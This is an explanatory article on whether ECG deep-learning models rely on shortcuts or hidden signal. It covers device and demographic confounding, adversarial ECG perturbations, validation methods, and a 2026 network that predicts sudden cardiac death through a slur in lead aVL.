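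A diagnostic network might not use an ECG's source to make its diagnosis, even if the network's features reveal that source. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,888 ECGs that one site in the PTB-XL dataset had recorded on two devices. Normal ECGs made up 82% of the recordings from one device and 29% of those from the other.

A linear model using ECGFounder's features distinguished the devices with an AUC of 0.96, even among patients with the same label (normal or not). Using label, age and sex instead gave an AUC of 0.75, which rose to 0.84 when the year of the recording was added. Features can therefore contain information about the recording even if they barely cluster by dataset, as ECGFounder's did in *Looking Beyond Accuracy*.

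The team then trained two linear classifiers to recognise a normal ECG from the same features. The exposed classifier learned from the data as they were. For the control classifier, the team weighted the recordings so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They tested both on new recordings, weighted first to keep the original link between device and diagnosis and then to reverse it. The excess fall in AUC is

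G = (Aₗᵢₙₖ − Aᵣₑᵥ) for the exposed classifier − (Aₗᵢₙₖ − Aᵣₑᵥ) for the control

where Aₗᵢₙₖ is the AUC with the original link and Aᵣₑᵥ is the AUC with the reversed one. The control is necessary because patients on the two devices differ in other ways, so reversing the link can lower the AUC of a classifier that never learned it.

| Features | Classifier | AUC, original link | AUC, reversed link |
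|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | Exposed | 0.943 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder | Control | 0.936 | 0.895 |
| CLEF-Small | Exposed | 0.903 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small | Control | 0.884 | 0.831 |

The excess fall was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small, a single-lead foundation model. Yet the device was harder to detect from CLEF-Small's features (AUC 0.90) than from ECGFounder's. The ease of detecting the device is therefore a poor guide to how much a diagnosis depends on it. On a second pair of devices, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated, ECGFounder's excess fall was close to zero.

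This is the most direct evidence here that an ECG classifier relies on a shortcut, but the shortcut may not be the hardware. A classifier that used only age, sex and recording year had an excess fall of 0.061, so the device partly reflected when the recording was made and who the patient was. With recordings from 1990 to 1999 only, the excess fall shrank to 0.014 for ECGFounder and 0.050 for CLEF-Small. On ECGs that a person had validated, it was 0.002 and 0.006 respectively, although some groups in that test had as few as seven recordings. Completely reversing the link is also a more extreme change than most real ones between hospitals.

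### Ethnicity and income

Mass General Brigham's *Leveraging AI to Detect ‘Hidden Signals’ in Electrocardiograms* describes a network that distinguishes people who call themselves Black from those who call themselves White. The researchers started with about 10 million ECGs from 1.76 million people in Massachusetts, recorded between 1971 and 2021, and kept only those from people without heart or brain disease. The network's reported success rate, just over 86%, appears to be an AUC.

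The QRS complex contributed substantially to the network's predictions of race. The patterns the network used were similar in Black and White newborns and diverged with age. The network also misclassified White people with low incomes as Black more often than White people with high incomes. The researchers see these findings as a sign that social and environmental conditions, not genes, produce the difference. That is plausible, but Black and White patients may also have had their ECGs at different clinics, on different machines or in different decades.

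*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* traces a shortcut of this kind more closely, using networks trained on heart ultrasound videos. Predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from characteristics that differed between racial groups in the training data. The ECG study would need a similar test outside Massachusetts.

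Detecting a patient's group does not necessarily distort a network's diagnosis. *A Review of Racial Differences and Disparities in ECG* describes a Mayo Clinic study of 97,829 patients in which ethnic differences in the ECG did not affect a network's ability to detect a low LVEF. The same review describes a Stanford model for heart failure that performed significantly worse for Black patients aged 40 or under, especially young Black women. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) tested predictions of future heart failure and found the smallest racial gaps in ECG-FM with pretraining and the largest in the same model without it. A gap in accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut, since the training data may contain too few examples from a group.

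### Changing a diagnosis without a visible change

Xintian Han and colleagues showed in 2020 that tiny changes to an ECG can reverse a network's diagnosis. Their 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, used the 8,528 single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge, which also supplied data for Beer and colleagues. They searched for small voltage changes that would mislead an accurate network, and kept them smooth so they would not look like noise. Cardiologists could not distinguish the altered traces from the originals, but the network switched its diagnosis between normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence.

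Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the network misclassified normal ECGs as atrial fibrillation in 74% of the traces tested, whereas two clinicians mislabelled 1.4%. An attacker would need direct access to the recording, which is unlikely in practice.

A simple linear model can fail in the same way, so this failure doesn't by itself show that the network had learned meaningless features. Suppose the linear model's score is a weighted sum of 5,000 voltages, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 per millivolt. Changing every voltage by 0.01 mV in the direction of its weight adds 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 to the score. If the score is the log odds of disease, a predicted risk of 5% rises to about 89%. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only 0.07, because most of its effects cancel out.

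*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* likewise notes that linear models are vulnerable, and that networks often work well on new data yet fail on slightly altered versions of data they have seen. The experiment by Han and colleagues therefore shows that their network responds to changes that clinicians ignore, but not that it uses such changes to diagnose unaltered ECGs. The experiment also doesn't distinguish hidden signal from shortcuts, because a faint but real sign of disease would be easy to fake too.

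### Testing at other hospitals

External validation is the standard test for shortcuts. Researchers run the trained network, without retraining it, on ECGs from a hospital that supplied no training data, preferably one with different machines, and compare the AUC with the original.

If the network's AUC does not drop at a second hospital, its accuracy does not depend on quirks of the first. But it may still depend on shortcuts common to both, such as pacemaker spikes, drug effects and age, which can predict disease almost anywhere.

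A lower AUC is harder to interpret because the new hospital may have different patients, define the diagnosis differently or process the signal in an unfamiliar way. Hughes and colleagues suspected signal processing when their low-LVEF network failed in UK Biobank. Plagwitz and colleagues matched patients by age and sex but still found lower accuracy on other datasets. With cases and non-cases weighted equally, accuracy fell by 0.08 for predicting sex and by 0.04 for atrial fibrillation. Differences in how ECGs were labelled in each dataset might explain some of the loss for atrial fibrillation, but probably not for sex.

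When researchers have several sources, they can leave out each one in turn, train on the rest and test on the missing one. Leinonen and colleagues compared this with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the sources before splitting the data. They used both methods to estimate how well a model would diagnose ECGs from a fifth source after training on four:

| Model | Average error in AUC, mixed sources | Average error in AUC, one source left out |
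|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 |
| Transformer network | +0.040 | −0.030 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 |

Mixing the sources made every model look better than it was. Leaving one source out gave performance estimates that were nearly right on average, but individual estimates could be far off. For the residual network, the errors in these estimates had a standard deviation of 0.137.

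The problem also affects models that use measurements instead of waveforms, so a short list of measurements does not guarantee that a model will work at a new hospital. Logistic regression and XGBoost used 20 measurements from lead II, plus age and sex. When the researchers trained on one source at a time, ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance elsewhere more for XGBoost than for the residual network for four of the five sources.

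Training on more sources does not fully solve the problem either. According to the photoacoustic study, adding devices helps only if each records a similar balance of healthy and ill people. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues pretrained an ECG model on four cohorts totalling 5.2 million recordings and concluded that the choice of cohort affects how well the model generalises.

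### Matching and adjusting

Researchers can also test for a suspected shortcut by comparing people who are alike in it. They can pair each patient with a healthy person of the same age and sex whose ECG came from the same machine, then recalculate the AUC. Detecting age, sex or the machine no longer helps the model tell the two apart. Calculating the AUC separately for each ethnic group tests for ethnicity as a shortcut in the same way, which is why the Mayo result for low LVEF is reassuring.

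Researchers can also check whether a suspected shortcut predicts the outcome at all. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* did this for networks that detect heart attacks. A model that used only the ECG machine's location, software version and cart number had an AUC of 0.495, about the same as chance, so a network would have gained little by detecting these details.

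The same researchers had first trained some of their networks to predict age and sex. To test whether this pretraining improved later results for heart attacks only because the networks had learned to detect those traits, they put each network's output into a logistic regression with the patient's true age and sex. For one residual network, the AUC was 0.814 without pretraining and 0.853 with it. Since the regression already included age and sex, the pretraining must have taught the network something else that was useful.

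These methods work only for variables that researchers have recorded. Matching patients by hospital, for example, would not remove differences between a hospital's emergency department and its clinics. Adjusting for too much can also remove real signs of disease, as when researchers match patients on medication and sicker patients take more of it.

### Removing parts of the signal

If researchers suspect that a network relies on muscle noise, they can filter out high frequencies and retrain it. If they suspect pacemaker spikes, they can delete the spikes or exclude patients with pacemakers before retraining. If the AUC stays the same, the network did not need what they removed. Without retraining, a network may do worse only because the altered ECGs are unfamiliar, as with reconstructed heartbeats.

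A fall in AUC does not establish its cause. A filter that removes muscle noise also blurs notches in the QRS complex, and a patient whose ECG contains a spike may also have real signs of disease elsewhere in the trace.

Mussabayeva and colleagues instead found the weighted sum of learned features that best separated the two devices among patients with the same diagnosis, and erased it. For ECGFounder, this reduced the excess fall in AUC from 0.023 to 0.002, while the control classifier's ordinary AUC fell by only 0.004. None of 100 randomly chosen sums, erased one at a time, worked as well.

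For CLEF-Small, the excess fell from 0.060 to 0.022, but the control classifier's AUC also fell by 0.039. The erased information had helped both to identify the device and to recognise a normal ECG. When the same information serves both tasks, erasing the shortcut also removes some of the medical signal.

### Outcomes that the network should not predict

A negative-control outcome is one that a network should predict poorly if it has learned the mechanism claimed for it. For example, if developers believe that a network detects electrical instability in the ventricles, they can check how well its risk score predicts deaths from cancer. If the score predicts these as well as it predicts sudden cardiac death, the network is probably detecting age or general frailty.

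A related way to check data for shortcuts is to train a new network on an implausible target. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes networks that researchers at Dartmouth Health trained to predict from knee X-rays whether patients often consumed refried beans or beer. The networks succeeded, which NYU attributes to subtle, unintended patterns in the images. Some of those patterns may still reflect real differences between patients, because diet and drinking vary with age, sex and body weight, which can all affect the knee.

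The suspected shortcut has to be related to both the control outcome and the real one. Cancer death is therefore a good control for age but a poor one for pacemaker spikes. If a network predicts the control poorly, there may just have been too few cases to detect an effect. A network that does predict the control could still be using real signal about the heart alongside the shortcut.

### Real traces that are not new signs of disease

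Some predictive patterns are real without being discoveries, as age shows. The ECG changes as the heart gets older, and networks can detect this in people far from the hospitals where they were trained, as the Mayo network did in Norway. But when a network that predicts death relies on age, it uses a fact already in the patient's record.

Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. It is legitimate for a risk score that has to work from the trace alone, but it would undermine a claim to have found a new sign of electrical instability.

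Using the gap between ECG age and true age instead introduces another problem. When a network can't estimate age precisely, its estimates tend towards the average. If the average age is 60, a network might estimate 50 for a typical 40-year-old, which is ten years too high, and 70 for a typical 80-year-old, which is ten years too low. Because older people die more often, an ECG age above the true age could then seem to protect people from death. Researchers therefore have to adjust for true age even when they study the gap.

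Drug effects on the ECG also reflect both biology and doctors' treatment choices. Dofetilide changes the heart's electrical recovery, and a patient's ECG shows this effect because a doctor prescribed the drug. If doctors switched to a drug with a different effect on the ECG, a network that relied on dofetilide's effect would become less accurate, even if the patients' underlying disease stayed the same.

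## A new warning sign for sudden cardiac death found through a network

Obermeyer's team, which found the slurring in lead aVL, wanted to build a network that predicts sudden cardiac death and to let people see what it responds to. *Nature* published the study in June 2026 with a *Peer Review File*, in which the team answers the referees' objections with new analyses. Several of these analyses test whether the network's predictions and the slur reflect danger in the heart or something else.

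Doctors rely mainly on a low LVEF to choose who should have an implanted defibrillator, a device that stops a dangerous heart rhythm with an electric shock. Obermeyer told Scientific American that many people who die suddenly had a normal ultrasound or never had one. Most defibrillators implanted because of a low LVEF never fire.

### Training on death certificates

The team matched more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 patients in Sweden to national death certificates, so the label did not depend on whether a doctor had ordered a particular test. The team left out ECGs recorded after a patient received a defibrillator. Otherwise the network could have learned to recognise the device, and the device could have prevented deaths that would have counted as cases. This exclusion does not by itself remove patients with ordinary pacemakers, and the network could still use their pacing spikes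 as a shortcut.

The network is a 64-layer residual network, a standard design. Sudden death is rare, so the team also trained it on related tasks. Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast episode about the study, describes three of the tasks. One part of the network predicts sudden cardiac death in everyone, one predicts it only among patients who died within a year, and one predicts a low LVEF in patients who had an ultrasound. The task limited to patients who died should make the network rely less on general frailty, which raises the risk of most kinds of death.

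### Interim and final results

The team trained the network on 30% of the Swedish patients, used another 30% to check results during the work, and kept the remaining 40% locked, so that nobody looked at it. The figures in the peer-review file come from the second 30%. In the cover letter, Obermeyer proposed to retrain the network on the combined 60%, freeze it and run it on the locked group. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the results from that group.

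| | During peer review | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish ECGs tested | 89,414 | 119,541 |
| Patients tested | 29,108 | 35,885 |
| AUC, sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| AUC, dangerous ventricular rhythms, US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC, arrhythmic cardiac arrest, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| Share of Swedish ECGs flagged as high risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden cardiac death within a year, flagged | 6.1% | 7.0% |
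| Sudden cardiac death within a year, low LVEF | 4.4% | 4.6% |

A locked test group protects well against overfitting, and the Swedish results improved. Training on twice as many patients probably helped. The analyses of the slur and of single leads in the peer-review file all use the interim network, so they should be compared with its score of 0.84, not with 0.87.

When the outcome is this rare, even a model with a high AUC misses many deaths. The interim network flagged about 1,570 ECGs, of which about 95 were followed by sudden death within a year. It did not flag about 370 other ECGs that also preceded a sudden death. These are counts of ECGs, and the number of people is much smaller. Only 112 patients died suddenly in a slightly larger version of the same group that included people with defibrillators.

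A low LVEF identified almost as many deaths as the network did (18% compared with 20%). The two methods mostly flag different people, and 86% of the final high-risk group had no known low LVEF, but many of those patients had never had it measured. In the interim results, more than half of the flagged ECGs came from people with no recorded LVEF. Since the team had trained the network partly to recognise a low LVEF, some of these people may have had an undiagnosed weak heart. Finding them would be useful, but it would not be evidence of a new kind of risk.

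Patients with a measured, normal LVEF provide better evidence. In the final results, those the network flagged had a 6.4% annual rate of sudden cardiac death, higher than the rate among patients with a low LVEF. But the network does not replace the ultrasound. It underestimated the risk among people with a measured LVEF, and adding LVEF improved predictions that already included the network's score.

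### Does the network detect dangerous rhythms?

Death certificates can list the wrong cause for a sudden death, so the team tested the network, without retraining it, on outcomes that doctors had established in other ways.

In the US data, from California, the outcome was a recorded episode of ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, the chaotic and fast heart rhythms that cause most sudden cardiac deaths. The interim network had learned from Swedish patients, but its AUC was higher in the California data (0.792) than in the Swedish data (0.743). One referee suspected that the network had not learned enough from the Swedish data.

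The team replied that American patients vary more in risk, which makes them easier to rank. The network's predicted risks had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points in the US and 0.9 in Sweden. The explanation is plausible, although the evidence for it comes from the network's own predictions. The team also argued that American hospitals earn more when they document these rhythms, and so look for them more often and record them more completely.

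More thorough recording could also inflate the AUC, because doctors monitor patients with known heart disease more closely. A network could then score well by recognising the patients whom doctors already monitor. The team tried to compare how often each country monitors patients, but found records of a portable monitor for only a handful of Swedish patients.

The other referee asked how a hospital elsewhere would decide whom to flag. The team had originally flagged the riskiest 1.8% in each country, which requires knowing how risk is distributed there. For the revision, the team used the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, in every country. In the US, this flagged 22.6% of ECGs instead of 1.8%, and 10.9% of the flagged ECGs were followed by a dangerous rhythm within a year.

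A hospital registry in Taiwan lists the cause of each cardiac arrest, so the team could test the network on arrests caused by a dangerous rhythm and, as a negative control, on arrests with other causes. With the same controls for both groups, the interim AUC was 0.769 for arrhythmic arrests and 0.585 for the others (95% confidence interval 0.545 to 0.662). The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

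This is good evidence that the network does not mainly recognise age or frailty. It does not exclude shortcuts specific to rhythm disorders, such as the effects of drugs prescribed for them. The test was also small, with about 67 arrhythmic cases among 4,107 ECGs, and all the patients had sought emergency care.

Defibrillators provide a more indirect test. If the network finds people at risk from dangerous rhythms, those with a defibrillator should die suddenly less often than expected from their scores. Obermeyer and Gossen's slides, *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, show the interim regression. The baseline risk is 0.44% a year. A high-risk ECG adds 5.41 percentage points, and having a defibrillator adds 0.54, because doctors give the device to people they are worried about. Together these make 6.39%, but people with both a high-risk ECG and a defibrillator had a risk 3.43 points (54%)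 lower.

The same calculation for patients with a low LVEF gave a benefit close to what randomised trials had found, which supports the method. But nobody assigned the defibrillators at random, so high-risk patients who received one may have had better care or fewer other illnesses than those who did not.

In Sweden, however, recorded dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of the events in the riskiest patients, and a referee asked whether the network was flagging deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. The team replied with a simulation, which showed that the share would fall in the same way if doctors were about 10% less likely to record the rhythm in the riskiest tenth of patients because these patients died before it could be recorded. Missing records could therefore explain the pattern, but the simulation doesn't establish that they do. The team added both explanations to the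 paper.

### Morphing a heartbeat

The team used morphing, which gradually changes a real ECG until the network rates it as high risk. This can show how the beat differs between high and low risk, whereas a heat map could have shown only which part of the beat mattered.

The code published with *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* first trains a variational autoencoder to generate heartbeats. A low-risk patient's beat then becomes a short list of latent factors z. The decoder D turns the factors into a beat, and the prediction network f gives that beat a risk score. The next step is to work out how the score would respond to a small change in each factor, and to move all the factors slightly in the direction that raises it. In its simplest form this is

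z_new = z + η ∇f(D(z))

where ∇ collects the slopes of the risk score with respect to each factor, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose there are two factors, and the score rises by 0.3 per unit of the first and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second. With η at 0.1, the first factor increases by 0.03 and the second decreases by 0.01. The decoder draws the new beat, the network scores it, and the slopes are calculated again, because they change as the beat changes. According to Code & Cure, the team repeated this several thousand times, which produces something like a film of a heartbeat becoming riskier.

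The autoencoder keeps the film realistic because changing the factors instead of the voltages restricts the search to beats that the decoder can produce. Without the autoencoder, the same procedure could raise the score through changes too small to see, as in the altered ECGs of Han and colleagues.

This restriction also means that morphing cannot show details the autoencoder leaves out, such as those that helped the networks in the Boston study. A decoder may also draw two changes together because they occur together in real patients, even if the network responds to only one of them. If the network has learned a shortcut that alters the shape of the beat, morphing will draw the shortcut.

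### What the morphs showed

Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists. The electrical axis shifted to the left. The R wave, which normally grows from one chest lead to the next, grew less than it should, a pattern doctors associate with coronary artery disease. Finding these known signs suggests that the method works and that the network relies partly on features cardiologists can already describe.

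The unfamiliar change was at the end of the QRS complex in lead aVL. In the low-risk beat, the voltage falls quickly from the R wave, dips below the baseline and returns. In the high-risk beat, it falls slowly and never crosses the baseline. One referee described this as a missing S wave. Obermeyer and Gossen describe the signal as petering out, and say the pattern is obvious once pointed out.

A referee was surprised that one lead stood out so clearly and asked whether the result depended on which ECG the morphing started from. The team answered that aVL had changed most visibly in several runs. Because they had judged this by eye, they added a numerical comparison of all 12 leads.

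The claim of novelty also needs a comparison with similar signs. The team's reply considers several:

- A longer time from the start of the QRS complex to its peak. High-risk beats did not have this, and their changes came later in the complex.
- Notches in the QRS complex after a heart attack. These make the trace more jagged, whereas the slur makes it smoother.
- Faint signals after the QRS complex called late potentials. They are too small to see on a standard ECG.
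- A wide QRS complex. Its duration was not related to the slur in these patients.

The reply does not discuss early repolarization, which can also appear as a slur at the end of the QRS complex. Measuring Jp in the same Swedish ECGs would show how often the two patterns occur together, and whether the new slur still predicts death in people without early repolarization.

### Turning the slur into numbers

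The team summarised the slur with two features. A first difference is the change in voltage from one sample to the next, and a second difference is the change in that change:

d(t) = x(t + 1) − x(t)

s(t) = d(t + 1) − d(t)

A steep trace has large first differences, and a trace with sharp bends has large second differences. The team's slides show running totals of both over time, which are lower for high-risk beats.

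An invented example shows why a slur lowers them. It adds up the absolute differences, though the team's exact formula may differ. The voltages are in millivolts at six successive moments near the end of the QRS complex.

| Beat | Voltages | Total of first differences | Total of second differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.40, 0.20, 0.00, −0.10, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Slurred | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
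| Sharp, half the height | 0.20, 0.10, 0.00, −0.05, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The sharp beat's first differences are −0.20, −0.20, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.00, and their absolute values add up to 0.60. The slurred beat starts and ends at the same voltages as the sharp beat but doesn't dip below the baseline, so its total is only 0.40. It also bends very little, so its second differences are close to zero.

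In the last row, halving the height of a sharp beat halves both totals, so its first differences add up to less than the slurred beat's. Unless the team's formula corrects for height, a low value could mean a slurred complex or just a small one. QRS height is a standard measurement that varies with body size and electrode position.

### The slur beside the standard measurements

One referee pointed out that the pattern in aVL is related to a known condition, a block in one branch of the heart's conduction system that turns the electrical axis to the left. The team responded with a regression that included the new feature and controlled for heart rate, the durations of the P wave and QRS complex, the QRS axis in two planes, the QT interval with and without correction for heart rate, and whether the corrected QT exceeded 500 ms.

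The table gives the increase in annual risk, in percentage points, when a feature is one standard deviation lower. The axis result comes from the model with the first difference.

| Feature | Sudden cardiac death | Dangerous ventricular rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| First difference in aVL | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.12 |
| QRS axis (lower means further left) | 0.08 | 0.32 |

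The average risk of sudden cardiac death was 0.52%, so 0.10 percentage points is an increase of about a fifth. The first difference adds about as much as the axis, an established measurement, even after adjustment for it. This is the best evidence that the slur contains information that standard intervals and axes lack. The second difference in aVL does not clearly add information about the risk of sudden death.

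The listed control variables omit wave amplitudes, as did the measurement tables in both large mortality studies. If low first differences partly reflect a small QRS complex, a table that included amplitudes might already contain much of their information. The list also omits age and sex. The slides illustrate the slur with patients and controls of the same age and sex, but a few matched tracings cannot replace adjusting for age and sex across all the patients.

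The results for other leads make aVL seem less distinctive. For sudden death, the first difference was statistically significant in nine of the 12 leads, and its coefficient was larger in seven other leads than in aVL, though in some only slightly. The second difference was significant in six leads, but in three of them a higher value went with a higher risk, the opposite of what would be expected from the slur. The team acknowledges that people notice the change most easily in aVL, and that aVL is only slightly more important numerically.

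### Most of the network's accuracy comes from elsewhere

Used alone, the first and second differences in aVL each have an AUC of 0.58 for sudden cardiac death, and the best AUC for either feature in any lead is 0.63. The network's AUC is 0.84. This means that in 100 pairs of one patient who had sudden cardiac death and one who did not, the network ranks about 16 pairs wrongly, compared with about 42 for either aVL feature.

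The gap is also large at the top of the ranking, where doctors would make decisions. Among the 1.8% of ECGs with the most extreme first difference in aVL, 1.4% preceded a sudden death within a year. The rate was 1.6% for the second difference. Both rates are about three times the average. The group that the network flagged had a rate of 6.1%, almost 12 times the average.

The team does not claim that the slur explains the network. In its reply, the team describes the features as a simple proxy for the shape in the morphs and says that this shape is only part of what the network uses. The features are meant to suggest hypotheses about the heart, and a weak predictor can do that. But the network's 0.84 does not measure how good the new sign is.

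The team also trained 12 networks, each on the full waveform from one lead. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 for leads III and aVF to 0.82 for leads II, aVR and V3 to V6. The aVL network reached 0.79, lower than eight of the others. In the 1.8% of ECGs that each network rated highest, the annual rate of sudden death was between 2% and 5%, compared with 6.1% for the network that used all 12 leads.

The team takes this as a sign of a process spread throughout the heart muscle. That is possible, but every lead records the whole heart from its own angle, so a fast heart rate, a wide QRS complex or signs of old age would appear in nearly any lead. Networks trained on single leads could therefore do well even if the patients had no diffuse disease.

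These results also matter for smartwatches, which record something close to lead I. Obermeyer's team told Scientific American that the model does only slightly worse on signals from consumer devices. The network trained on lead I had an AUC of 0.79, not much lower than the 12-lead network's, but the patients it rated highest had an annual risk of 3.4%, little more than half the risk in the group flagged with 12 leads.

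Besides the slur, the network could be using familiar measurements, combinations of them, signal that nobody has named, and shortcuts. The morphs already show two familiar signs. Age and sex may also contribute. When the team compared the network with LVEF, it put LVEF into a regression with age and sex "just as we do for the ECG model", which suggests that the network's score also included age and sex. Age and sex were apparently not added to the difference features.

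A model trained on the full table of ECG measurements from the same Swedish patients would show how much of the network's 0.84 can be explained by features clinicians already measure. The peer-review file includes a comparison of the network with LVEF but no such baseline, although the team had at least the intervals and axes for its regressions.

Results from other patients give only a rough idea of how well a tabular model, which uses a table of ECG measurements, would do in Sweden. In *Performance of the 12-lead ECG in predicting short- and long-term risk*, decision trees given 12SL measurements predicted sudden cardiac death with an AUC of 0.68, or about 0.6 when cases and controls had similar risk factors. All 17,625 patients had undergone an X-ray examination of their coronary arteries, so most of them probably had known or suspected heart disease, which makes future deaths harder to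 pick out than in a general population. In the 2026 comparison by Ahola and colleagues, similar trees reached 0.796 and outperformed a neural network that used the waveforms. In Sweden, a tabular model would leave little for hidden signal to explain if its AUC were 0.80, but a lot if it were 0.70.

### Scarring as a possible cause

The team hypothesizes that the slur comes from fibrosis, fine scar tissue between the muscle cells. Electrical activation normally crosses the ventricles as an orderly wave, but scar tissue could scatter it, sending parts of it in different directions.

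On an ECG, this would change the angle between the heart vector and each lead. A lead records 87% of the largest possible voltage at 30 degrees, but only 17% at 80 degrees. Obermeyer and Gossen propose that scatter turns the wave towards a right angle with lead aVL late in the QRS complex, so the signal fades. Scattered tissue could also cause dangerous rhythms, because activation that takes irregular routes can return to muscle that has already recovered and reactivate it.

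A turn of the heart vector alone would not explain the other leads, since a vector that turns away from one lead turns towards another. But parts of a scattered wave that point in different directions also cancel one another. This shortens the heart vector and could smooth the trace in many leads, which would fit the finding that low first differences mark risk in nine leads, although any other cause of small QRS complexes would fit it too.

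Some of the patients had had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart. Doctors order these scans for selected patients, so the findings may not apply to the rest. According to the slides, mild, diffuse signs of scarring appeared only in high-risk patients, and in a third of them. In the other two-thirds, any scarring may be too fine for MRI to detect, or the hypothesis may be wrong for them.

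Biopsies could settle this, but taking a sample of heart muscle is invasive, and Obermeyer describes the link as preliminary until someone has taken those samples. The team labeled the hypothesis as speculative at one referee's request. The slides sum up cardiologists' reaction to diffuse scarring as "meh". They also mention work in progress to link the ECGs to biopsy results at Lund in Sweden, along with genetic studies in UK Biobank.

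### What other researchers can check

The team has not released the trained network's weights. One referee was disappointed, arguing that the weights don't identify any patient and that the work is hard to reproduce without them. The team replied that it would prefer to release them, but that nobody yet knows how European data protection law applies to a model trained on Swedish records. It planned to reconsider after publication.

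Other groups can still test parts of the study. The code is public, though the same referee found its documentation thin, and the Taiwanese recordings are open to researchers. Researchers can test the difference features without the network or the Swedish data. According to the slides, these features also predicted sudden death or dangerous rhythms in Taiwan and California, but the original team ran that test itself. Hospitals with ECGs linked to death records could repeat it and add amplitudes, age and sex to the regression.

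*Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* (Dockrill, 2026) covered the study in November without mentioning any independent replication. It quotes praise from Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University who was not part of the team but reviewed the study for *Nature* and wrote a commentary for the journal. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for cardiac arrest prevention at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, told *Scientific American* that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Obermeyer agrees that a high-risk ECG alone is no reason to implant one, and suggests using it to decide who needs further tests.

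A follow-up study is under way. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that clinicians will offer flagged patients a patch that monitors the heart continuously. According to its slides, the team plans to run the network on stored ECGs in Sweden, the US and Taiwan, choose high-risk patients at random along with some low-risk ones, and have them wear a monitor for two to four weeks. If a dangerous rhythm occurred, it would then be equally likely to be recorded in either group, which was not true of the hospital records in the original study.

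## Accuracy, readability and proof of benefit in the clinic

A hospital that wants to use ECGs to find people at risk could choose a model that doctors can read over a network as opaque as the one that led to the slur in lead aVL, and accept some loss of accuracy. It could also test whether patients do better when doctors see a model's output, without asking how the model works.

### What a clinician can check

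| Design | What a clinician can check | What can fail unnoticed | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula | Every input and its effect on the score | Disease that changes other parts of the ECG | A few measurements that most ECG machines report |
| Decision trees with hundreds of measurements | Each input, but not how they combine | A wrong measurement or a change of software | One manufacturer's full list of measurements |
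| Network that outputs measurements | Each measurement, against the trace | Estimates that are too close to average in unusual patients | Thousands of ECGs that another program has measured |
| Concept bottleneck | Each concept, such as "wide QRS complex" | Other information carried by the concept scores | ECGs that people have labelled with every concept |
| Opaque network | Only the prediction, against a later test | Shortcuts and unfamiliar signal processing | Digital waveforms, usually from many thousands of patients |

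A short formula lets a doctor catch a measurement error in a single patient's ECG. In the five-measurement formula for low LVEF, each millisecond of QRS duration adds 0.0203 to the score. If the software reads a 90 ms QRS complex as 130 ms, the score rises by 0.81 and the predicted odds of a low LVEF more than double. The doctor can see which input caused the rise and remeasure it on the trace.

Checking every input for errors is impractical when a model has hundreds. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and errors are independent, about 73% of forms will have at least one. With Stanford's 555 ECG measurements, the share would be 99.6%. The real share would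 be lower because ECG software makes errors in clusters, with one misplaced wave boundary changing several measurements. Most errors would barely change the prediction, but a doctor could not tell which ones mattered.

ECGXtract uses networks only to measure the ECG, so a doctor or a simple model could make the prediction. Abuzied and colleagues trained a separate network for each measurement to reproduce values from the University of Glasgow's program, not GE's 12SL. They wanted to help hospitals that cannot afford commercial software. A network that uses only lead II trains in about 15 minutes and processes 1,000 ECGs in 1.4 seconds.

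ECGXtract's measurements are still rough. With lead II alone, their correlation with the Glasgow values was 0.885 for heart rate, 0.756 for QRS duration and 0.742 for the PR interval, which leaves 45% of the variation in the PR interval unexplained. ECGXtract agreed with Glasgow more closely than the rule-based program ECGDeli did on nine of ten measurements, but the team acknowledges that its networks had learned Glasgow's definitions. Despite the paper's title, none of its six experiments tests a diagnosis.

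A network may also report a value for an ECG feature without measuring that feature. For instance, it could estimate a plausible QT interval from heart rate alone, but it would then be most wrong in patients whose QT interval is dangerously long or short for their heart rate.

A concept bottleneck scores concepts that people have chosen, such as a wide QRS complex or an inverted T wave, and then predicts the outcome from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. *TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks: people must label the concepts, accuracy often drops, and the network may learn concepts other than the intended ones.

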